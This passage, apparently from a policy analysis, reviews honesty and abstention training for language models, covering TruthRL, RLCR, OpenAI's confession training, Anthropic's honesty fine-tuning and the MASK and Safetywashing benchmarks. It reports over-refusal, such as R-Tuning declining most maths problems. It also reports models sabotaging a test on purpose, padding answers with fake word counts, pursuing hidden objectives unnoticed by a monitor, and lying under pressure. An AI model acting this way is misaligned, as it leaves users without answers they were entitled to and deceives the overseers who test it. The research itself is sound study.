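The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages over all four sets. In the first three rows, the model could read retrieved documents, and in the last three it had to rely on memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
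| Binary reward, with documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL, with documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| None, from memory | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward, from memory | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL, from memory | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than 60%, both when the model had documents and when it answered from memory. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points with documents, perhaps because the model learned to read them better, but fell by 1.1 points from memory. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B the same way, its accuracy fell by 1.0 point with documents and 4.1 without. The binary reward always produced higher accuracy than TruthRL, by 5.7 to 10.3 points, so a developer who wants the highest accuracy score has a reason to avoid TruthRL.

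Larger models seem to have less to gain. On CRAG with documents, the share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Over-refusal

A model can also decline too much. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the reward for "I don't know". Raising it from 0 to 0.5 means an answer needs a 75% chance of being right, instead of 50%, to be worth giving. On CRAG with documents, the model then declined 33.7% of questions, up from 24.0%. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell further, from 56.6% to 50.5%. In effect, about six in ten of the additional refusals replaced a right answer.

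The reward encourages roughly this behavior, even though it sounds like a failure. A question the model has a 60% chance of getting right falls between the two thresholds, so the stricter model should decline it. This kind of over-refusal happens when the threshold doesn't match the use, and no single threshold suits every customer.

Other methods produce refusals that no sensible threshold would justify. R-Tuning, an older method that the researchers ran for comparison, trains the model by imitation. They sampled 256 of the model's answers to each training question, and if none was right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" in the training data. After training on CRAG, the model declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, although nothing suggests that it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. The TruthRL model declined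 2.7% of the same problems and got 84.6% right.

The way a developer checks answers can also cause over-refusal. TruthRL normally uses an AI judge to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. When the researchers replaced the judge with a simple rule-based check, the model learned to decline nearly everything. It answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions incorrectly and almost none correctly.

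One of their examples suggests why. The model answered zero when asked how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The reference answer was a sentence saying that she had never won it but had been nominated twice. The AI judge accepted the model's answer, but a program that looks for matching text could easily reject it. If such a program marks enough right answers wrong, the model gets more reward for declining than for answering.

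Once a model always declines to answer, it may not recover, because all the answers in each group receive the same reward. None is above average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes this type of collapse and proposes a fix.

Newer work tries to make refusals more selective or more useful. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for declining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters, rewarding it for declining to answer unanswerable questions and for identifying the missing information. The model became much better at both, still did well on answerable questions, and handled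 unanswerable ones about as well as some much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

That second skill complicates a safety-only exemption. Saying "I can't answer until you tell me which year you mean" prevents a false statement, as a plain "I can't answer" would, but it also helps the user get the task done.

### Adjustable caution

If no threshold suits everyone, a model should adjust to the one it is given. RLCR provides a way to do this because its reward is proportional to the model's average score over all thresholds. Suppose the threshold rule is rescaled so that a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and declining scores 0. Let o be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t then scores o − t at each threshold below q and 0 at the others. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is qo − q²/2. Twice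 that is 2qo − q², which equals the RLCR reward, o − (q − o)², because o² = o.

A reward with a single confidence threshold teaches a model much less about calibration. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining, which taught it only whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. When they then asked it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's.

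However, an RLCR model always answers, so someone still has to decide whether its confidence is high enough to accept the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train the model to make that decision itself, using a threshold written into the prompt. An earlier attempt by Wu and others had failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests for a similar skill by checking whether the ratio of right to wrong answers rises with the threshold.

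*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws more cautious conclusions about how well such skills transfer. It compares reinforcement learning with a separate selector that decides which of a model's answers to give, using two thresholds not used in training. On the trivia test TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers than a calibrated confidence filter and got a smaller share of them wrong. But the experiments did not establish that a model can decline reliably on questions from a different dataset. A developer could therefore find it hard to qualify for an exemption that required proof of reliable abstention in general, even if its training works well on its own tests.

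### How much of the signal is AI feedback

These methods have similar aims, but they depend on AI to very different degrees.

| Method | What decides whether an answer is right | What AI contributes to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Answer key, checked by a program | Nothing in the main version |
| TruthRL | Reference answer | A judge compares the two answers |
| R-Tuning | Reference answer | The model's own failures determine which labels change |
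| Consistency check in *Nature* | Nothing outside the model | The model compares its own two answers; no training |

RLCR needs no AI judge during training. Damani and colleagues used one only to grade some of the tests afterwards. In a variant of the mathematics run, they also trained the model on analyses of uncertainty that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 500 examples. The variant was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.18 on other subjects instead of 0.25, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

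Other researchers combine the sources. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses reference answers to decide what is correct and takes the model's confidence from the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), an AI judge only decides whether a response counts as an answer or a refusal, and is instructed not to solve the question.

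A ban on AI feedback would therefore permit the main version of RLCR but forbid TruthRL in its normal form, although both are meant to stop a model from bluffing. If a developer complied by replacing TruthRL's judge with a crude text-matching program, the model might learn to decline almost everything. Damani and colleagues used text matching on HotpotQA without this problem, probably because the answers were short and the model got no reward for declining.

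Drafters could permit AI judges that only compare an answer with a reference answer, and forbid judges that assess truth without one. This would protect TruthRL, but the same judge can also score training that rewards only accuracy. The two rewards differ only in the score for "I don't know", which is −1 under the binary reward and 0 under TruthRL. To enforce an exemption for abstention training, a regulator would have to inspect the reward and check that the developer did not change it later.

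## OpenAI's confessions, which reward honesty apart from the answer

Most rewards for calibration and abstention act on the whole response, so they can change the answer a user receives. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a form of honesty training meant to avoid changing the answer. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, the confession, which reports whether the answer followed instructions and where it took shortcuts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and that reward does not affect the reward for the answer.

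### A report with its own reward

The model's answer is rewarded through ordinary reinforcement learning. In some cases, the model then receives a system message with a request for a confession. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model lists in its confession every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is, and how well the confession covers the uncertainties.

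In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model missed the required lengths but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a grader that didn't count. In its confession, the model marked the word-count instruction as failed.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model that cheats on a task might still admit it. They imagine a programming problem so hard that the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so training favors cheating. Suppose the confession judge would accept a false denial 50% of the time and an honest admission 80% of the time, and that the answer and the confession can each earn one point. Cheating and admitting it earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 points on average, while cheating and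 denying it earns 1.0. If the model lost its reward for the answer by admitting that it cheated, admitting would earn only 0.8 and training would favor denial.

Barak and colleagues expect judges to accept honest admissions more often because checking one specified fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. But the model keeps its reward for cheating, so the confession reward doesn't directly discourage cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it.

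### How often misbehavior went unreported

The researchers tested the model on tasks that were unlike its training data and chosen to provoke hallucinations, broken instructions, cheating and scheming. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* describes one test with a hidden rule that the model would lose its knowledge if it scored above 50%. The model deliberately answered half the questions wrong, then wrote in its confession that "we sabotaged half of them".

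Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehavior that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a more direct measure. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model reported its misbehavior at least half the time.

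The article also breaks down the results of the five hallucination evaluations. The published shares add up to 95.3%.

| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a hallucination | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer contained none | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore reported about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to a hallucination in about a fifth of the answers that contained none. A model can't confess to an error it has no way of noticing, so the high reporting rate suggests that in these tests the model usually had some sign that its answer was unreliable.

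Training accounts for only part of this. Barak and colleagues used a newer, somewhat improved training run to compare confessions before and after training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference, because the untrained model's reports were already mostly right. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often named the misbehavior as the reason it had failed an instruction, and less often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Results on the test for deliberate underperformance seemed to get worse, mainly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

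Some of this improvement may come from checking work more carefully rather than from greater honesty, for example when a model moves from "unsure" to "failed". OpenAI also found that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. Better confessions will therefore require models that are better at finding their own errors, a skill that is useful well beyond confessions.

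### Whether the answers stay the same

Confession training is still the strongest candidate so far for safety-only training. Fact-checking rewards, abstention rewards and training against sycophancy all succeed by changing what the model tells the user, whereas confession training could succeed completely without changing any answers. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the original model's row in the table would then stay the same, but each answer would come with an accurate report. The training would pass an effect test based on any column of that table.

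OpenAI says it compared the model with a control trained the same way but without confessions, which is the right comparison. Its announcement gives no scores for either model on the original tasks, so its claim that answers stay the same relies on how the rewards were designed.

That design separates the rewards but not the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine everything the model writes. In simplified form, one training step changes the weights in proportion to

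A₁ × ∇ ln p(answer) + A₂ × ∇ ln p(confession)

Here A₁ and A₂ measure how far above average each output's reward was, and ∇ ln p is the change in the weights that would make that output more likely. The confession's reward appears only in the second term, so it never rewards the model for an answer. But both terms adjust the same weights, so training the confession can alter later answers. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to OpenAI's method, warning that it could in theory reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

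A related experiment found little effect of this kind. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They tested it on much longer tasks in which the system prompt gave it a secret objective, such as booking flights only with American Airlines even though they cost far more. They scored its admissions with F1, a measure that is high only when a model admits most of its secret objectives and rarely claims one it doesn't have. The score rose from 0 to 0.98.

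The training greatly changed the model's reports, but it did not significantly change how often the model completed the secret objective or avoided a monitor's suspicion. However, the researchers also trained the model on the wrong answers in the first part of each conversation, which deliberately lowered its accuracy on those questions. Their method therefore lacks the appeal of OpenAI's, which rewards honesty separately from the answer.

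*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained mid-sized models toward dishonesty, using plausible but false reasoning that the models had written themselves. This training usually had nearly the same effects as training on true reasoning, and its effects spread only weakly to unrelated kinds of dishonesty. If honesty spreads as weakly as dishonesty did there, confession training may leave most answers unchanged.

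### Anthropic's honesty fine-tuning

Training the answer itself to be honest has larger effects. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, a study of 32 models that displayed different forms of dishonesty. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the best single method was fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encouraged deception, using data unrelated to the tests. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

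The study also tested ways to detect lies. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful statement, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Asking a model to classify its own statements scored 0.82. Using an honesty-trained model as the classifier raised the score modestly, to 0.88. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found that detectors trained to spot lies barely beat simple prompting on some kinds of lie, and that larger models with a prompt often did better.

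Anthropic also trained models to adopt a separate honest persona, which resembles OpenAI's separate output but worked less well than simple fine-tuning and prompting. A developer could therefore have to choose between training that is easier to exempt and training that works better, as with separately trained confidence. OpenAI's results don't settle whether this tradeoff exists, because OpenAI trained a more capable model with reinforcement learning and used different tests.

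Results from deliberately dishonest models also need care. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Such a model may be wrong rather than lying, and then a test of lie detection does not measure whether lies can be detected.

A model can also confess to things it hasn't done. When Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama-3.3-70B about four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, it confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs. So a high confession rate is weak evidence of honesty unless researchers also count false confessions.

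In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics, rather than models made to lie for research. The Chinese models often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

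The researchers adapted two kinds of training data from Anthropic's study: honest answers to prompts that encouraged deception, and honest confessions to deception from earlier in a conversation. Neither covered the censored topics. The researchers then asked each model 90 questions, ten times each, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking recovered 26% of the facts before training and 73% afterwards.

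The training data didn't include these facts, so the training elicited knowledge the model already had. An effect test that forbids raising accuracy would rule out such a large gain in correct answers to ordinary questions. Honesty may not explain all of the gain, since training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, perhaps by weakening the censorship. The result makes the problem of shared weights harder to dismiss, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of data, so we can't infer that training on confessions alone would change answers this much.

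### Keeping the report in separate weights

Dietz and colleagues avoid that problem by training the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that a developer can switch on and off. The model writes its answer with the adapter off. The developer then switches it on, and the model reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail. The review never goes back into the conversation, so training the adapter can't change the answers that the model writes with it off.

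They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. The model never admitted to this behavior without the adapter, but with it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which had no knowledge of the invented biases, flagged only 46.1% of the affected answers. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost.

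This method more clearly passes a test based on its effect on the model's answers than OpenAI's does, because a regulator could confirm without any capability tests that the original weights hadn't changed. But it still relies on AI feedback, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the training prompts, judged the model's responses and wrote the reviews that the adapter learned to imitate. A ban on using one AI model to train another would therefore cover the method, even though it has an unusually clear safety purpose and no effect on the answers.

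### Gains from using the report

Even if the answers stay the same, the confessions can be used to improve what reaches the user. VentureBeat suggests that a company could reject an answer, or send it to a person for review, when the confession indicates a problem.

In the hallucination tests, about 44% of the classified answers contained a hallucination. If a company had withheld every answer whose confession admitted to one, only about 6% of the remaining answers would have contained a hallucination. But it would have withheld slightly more than half of the answers, and about a fifth of those had no hallucination. The tests were meant to provoke errors, so in normal use hallucinations would probably be less common and withholding answers this way would probably help less.

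The company could also ask the model to try again whenever it confessed. If each new attempt had the same chances as the first, users would eventually receive an answer to every question, and about 94% of those answers would contain no hallucination. Real gains would be smaller, because a model often repeats its mistake when asked the same question again.

An effect test therefore has to specify whether it measures the model or the whole product. Confession training could leave the model's accuracy unchanged and still make the product much more reliable once a filter uses the model's reports. Only part of that gain would come from the training, since a filter could also use the less precise reports of a model without confession training. A regulator could try to exempt the training and restrict the filter, but that would restrict the part of the product that protects users from the bad answers.

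Developers can also use confessions to improve later training, for instance by removing answers the model admits it got by cheating or by fixing the tests that allowed the cheating. OpenAI's announcement lists better training as a benefit of finding such shortcuts, along with better monitoring and greater trust in the model's outputs. A regulator applying a sole-purpose test could cite that statement against the company.

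Drafters could grant an exemption only if developers keep confessions out of any decision about which answers to reward or train on. This would keep the reward for honesty separate from the reward for the answer, which encourages honest reports, since penalizing admitted cheating would discourage the model from admitting it. But developers then couldn't use confessions to remove dishonest examples from their training data, a use that many supporters of a ban would presumably want.

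### An AI judge without an answer key

To test confessions with a weak judge, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of specified lengths and used a weaker model that was bad at counting to judge both the answers and the confessions. The judge accepted wrong answers more and more often, so apparent accuracy rose while true accuracy fell. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model reported nearly all its failures. Even this judge could usually confirm a wrong word count once a confession pointed it out. Many faults are harder to confirm, so this result may not extend to tasks such as research or legal analysis.

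Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a condition under which training with a checker makes a model honest. Their model solves logic problems and can support one kind of verdict with a certificate, a piece of evidence that the checker can test. It has no way to prove the other kind. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

p × r/b > 1 + κ

Here p is the rate at which the checker accepts certificates, weighted toward problems where the model still gives both verdicts. r/b is the ratio of the reward for an accepted certificate to the reward for the verdict that can't be checked, and κ reflects how often the uncheckable verdict is right. If r/b is 2 and κ is 0.2, the checker has to accept more than 60% of the certificates.

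The acceptance rate changes during training, so the order of training matters. When the researchers started with a large reward for certificates and then reduced it, the model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When they used the smaller reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%. This experiment rewarded the answer itself, so the numbers don't apply to confessions. But training with the checker also raised the acceptance rate, which suggests the model stayed honest partly because it became better at proving its answers. A regulator would have trouble counting that as honesty without also counting it as capability.

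OpenAI's confession judge doesn't need an answer key, so a rule that allowed AI judges only to compare answers with a reference would forbid it, though a rule that let them return scores but not text would permit it. Because the judge needs no answer key, OpenAI can also add confessions to almost any training task. Barak and colleagues want to include them in all the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses to build its products, so that spending on honesty grows with spending on capability. Confession training would then happen in the same runs that make the model more capable, and a regulator would have to exempt one of a run's two rewards instead of the whole run.

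## Tests of whether honesty can be measured apart from capability

A regulator could exempt the honesty part of a training run only if it could measure honesty and capability separately. Safety researchers have worked on that problem since at least 2022, partly to stop people from presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

### A norm against advancing capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argued that safety research should avoid improving AI systems' general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and planning. They regard the effect of these improvements on safety as mixed, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage. They use the term "capabilities externality" for a capability gain that is a side effect of safety work.

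In "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Training for accuracy plainly advances capability, so they advise anyone who wants a clear gain in safety to work on the other two. They value honesty mainly because a deceptive model could hide its plans until people could no longer correct it, while operators could ask an honest model what it intended.

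Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves its safety goal and how much it changes scores on general capability tests. In the lenient version of their norm, safety has to improve more than capability. In the strict version, capability should hardly change. The lenient version requires a way to compare the two gains, which they don't supply. If a model's rate of lying falls by 20 points and its accuracy rises by 4 points, someone still has to decide how much accuracy a point of honesty is worth.

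Their checklist for researchers also includes a question about whether a project advances any of a long list of general goals, including helpfulness, informativeness, following clear instructions and recursive self-improvement. Much honesty training would get a yes for at least one of these, although they treat a yes as evidence rather than proof. They were not persuaded by teams that justify capability work by their own good motives, so they judge a project more by its effects than by its purpose.

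### Twelve capability tests and one score

The norm is useful only if some safety measures are separate from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, checked this in *Safetywashing* (2024) for many common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

Researchers began with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and tests of common sense and medical knowledge. One version covered 26 chat models and another 27 base models, which had gone through pretraining only. They standardized each column so that 0 means an average score and 1 means one standard deviation above average.

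Next they calculated the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. A model's weighted total is its capability score:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardized result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. With only two benchmarks, positively correlated, each weight would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. Among the chat models, this single score captured 70.8% of the variation across all 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

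Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Four models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones.

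Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. That threshold is a convention. For comparison, they report that the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

| Safety measure (higher is safer) | Compared with | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
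| TruthfulQA | Capability score | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | Accuracy on MMLU | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| Calibration, by RMS calibration error | Accuracy on MMLU | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Capability score | −66.8% | −65.6% |

If one score captures 70.8% of the variation in 12 tests, a typical test has a correlation of about 84% with that score (the square root of 0.708). TruthfulQA therefore tracked capability almost as closely as the capability tests did. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks across all the areas they studied also tracked capability closely.

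### Why the correlations differ

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions about common misconceptions. In the version Ren and colleagues used, the model picks one answer from a list, and a model with more factual knowledge will pick the right answer more often. The test mostly measures knowledge because it never gives the model a reason to say something it doesn't believe.

For calibration, the result depends on the formula. Let c be a stated confidence and a the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Averaged over all answers,

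Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 75%. The first is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second has a better (lower) score of 0.0225 + 0.09, or about 0.11. RMS calibration error, the square root of the first term alone, correctly ranks the first model as better calibrated, with an error of 0 compared with 0.15 for the second.

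Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models. This matters for RLCR, a training method whose reward contains a Brier term, because a developer who reported only the trained model's Brier score could present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration.

The sycophancy benchmark measures how often a model repeats the answer a user prefers, and more capable models did so more often. Since the base models showed nearly the same trend, preference training can't be the whole explanation. A capable model may be better at working out which answer a user would like, though Ren and colleagues didn't test this.

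"Safetywashing" suggests that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave often don't. But it warns against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, and its results on BBQ, a bias benchmark, show why. The correlation with capability was 76.8% on the version that gives the model enough context to answer correctly, and −37.3% on the version where the context is ambiguous.

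### How MASK separates belief from statement

Sycophancy is only one kind of dishonest behavior. In the later MASK paper, Ren and colleagues tested a wider range, using about 1,500 situations that contributors wrote to tempt a model to lie. In some, the model has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. In others, it has to invent a statistic or defend a false statement it has already made.

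Each situation concerns a fact that the tester can check, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester gives the model the pressure prompt, which might cast it as a publicist for the zoo. In separate conversations, the tester asks the plain question three times. For yes-or-no facts, the tester also asks two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. When the pressure prompt supplies the fact, the test skips this step and assumes the model knows it.

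An AI judge converts each reply into a definite value or marks it as evasive. A program then compares the model's statement under pressure with its belief to measure honesty, and its belief with the truth to measure accuracy. The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated results 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, and its answers matched the benchmark's result in 83.6% of cases.

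Ren and colleagues ranked 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but also to lie more often (a rank correlation of −59.9% with honesty).

The second figure needs care because the honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief count towards it. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scores as more honest than the much more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it lied in 13.1% of cases, compared with 26.6% for Claude. But Llama made an honest statement in only 13.9% of cases, while Claude did so in 47.6%. In the remaining 73% of its cases, Llama was evasive or had no consistent belief. When the researchers left out cases without a belief, the negative trend became weaker. When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of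 ten attempts, the trend disappeared. There is therefore good evidence that scale did not make these models more honest, but weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

When a reader raised the scoring problem, Ren and colleagues defended keeping evasive answers in the total because a model that always evades tells no lies. That is a reasonable definition of not lying, but if the test decided an exemption, a developer could pass by training its model to evade questions.

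A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49* made the more basic objection that capable models may just be better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. The self-reports are some evidence against this, because GPT-4o usually acknowledged the lie once out of the role. But a model that writes a false press release on request may be obeying an instruction more than deceiving anyone, and MASK does not clearly distinguish the two.

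### Newer models

The models in both papers are now several generations old, and the pattern has since changed. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, the top honesty score had reached 96.1 by September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 in its reasoning mode, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9. A later copy of the table, Scale Labs' *MASK*, has a top score of 96.3. But Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* applied the benchmark to a range of leading models and found that only four scored above 80, while 30% scored below 50.

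*Smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the leaderboard with three capability tests. The correlation was 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 0.47 with LiveBench and 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1. All three are positive, though the first is compatible with no relation, whereas Ren and colleagues found a negative correlation with computing power. The two analyses use different models and measures of capability, so they don't contradict each other.

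*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a 2026 replication, reports that accuracy still rises with training compute across seven newer models. Most of these models also follow the earlier trend of honesty falling as compute rises. But two, which the preview does not name, are far more honest than the trend predicts and rank at or near the top for accuracy. The preview cautions that estimates of training compute are uncertain and don't capture differences in data and post-training.

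Other comparisons suggest that developers' choices matter more than scale. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led its capability rankings but came ninth on an index of risky behavior, which includes MASK and a test of overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5 was second on capability and had the safest score. The index averages six tests, so it is weak evidence about honesty alone. But models of similar capability can differ a great deal in how often they lie, so researchers can measure honesty separately from capability, though this doesn't show whether developers can improve it separately.

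### Correlations as a legal test

A drafter might turn these figures into a simple rule, for example by exempting any training that aims to improve a safety measure with a capability correlation below 40%. That rule would exempt work on sycophancy and RMS calibration error, but not work on TruthfulQA.

The correlation is too unstable for this purpose. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 40% across 26 unrelated models is compatible with a true value from about 0% to 70%. Models from the same developer are related, so the real uncertainty is greater. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents and found that correlations could change greatly as they added models. One safety measure's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks,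 with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18.

The correlation with capability also depends on the choice of score. In one of those benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether the behavior was unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for a score that credits correct verdicts on both safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 for a score that credits them only on safe records. A developer could therefore qualify for the exemption by changing the formula. On the benchmark's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

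A benchmark's name also doesn't establish what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks about the same concept. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. If honesty benchmarks behave similarly, a developer could choose whichever one produced the result it wanted.

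A regulator has to ask whether training a model to be more honest also makes it more capable. Even a perfectly stable correlation between honesty and capability across models wouldn't establish this. Height and weight are correlated across people, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller. Similarly, more honest models could tend to be more capable even if training one model to be more honest didn't increase its capability.

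In the earlier training cases, a measure's correlation with capability across models did not predict how training would change capability. Calibration error has a low correlation with accuracy across models, so the rule would exempt RLCR, but an RLCR run raised accuracy by 22 points on the subject it trained on. The synthetic data that taught Google's models to ignore irrelevant opinions barely changed their general ability, even though resistance to sycophancy has a strong negative correlation with capability.

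A fixed limit on the honesty score would avoid the problems with correlations, but it would not measure capability. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, xAI set such a limit for its own models, a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK. A week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result raised no serious concern because the model was meant for coding.

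### A before-and-after test

To find out what a training run does, a regulator would have to compare the same model before and after it. The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend could become a procedure like this:

1. The regulator fixes the starting model and prepares a large set of private questions on general knowledge, reasoning, coding and AI research. None of them may overlap with the training data.
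2. The developer makes two copies of the model. One gets the honesty training. The other, the control, gets the same amount of training without the honesty data or reward.
3. An independent tester puts every question to both copies, with no pressure from a user and an instruction to give a best guess.
4. The tester also measures honesty, counting honest statements as well as lies, so that a model can't pass by evading.
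5. The training passes if honesty improves and the gain in capability stays below a set mark.

The regulator needs the control because even ordinary further training can change a model's scores, as it did by up to 3.6 points in the synthetic-data experiment. The instruction to guess stops a developer from using refusals to conceal what the model has newly learned. The questions should cover AI research because that skill matters more than trivia to a ban on AI improving AI.

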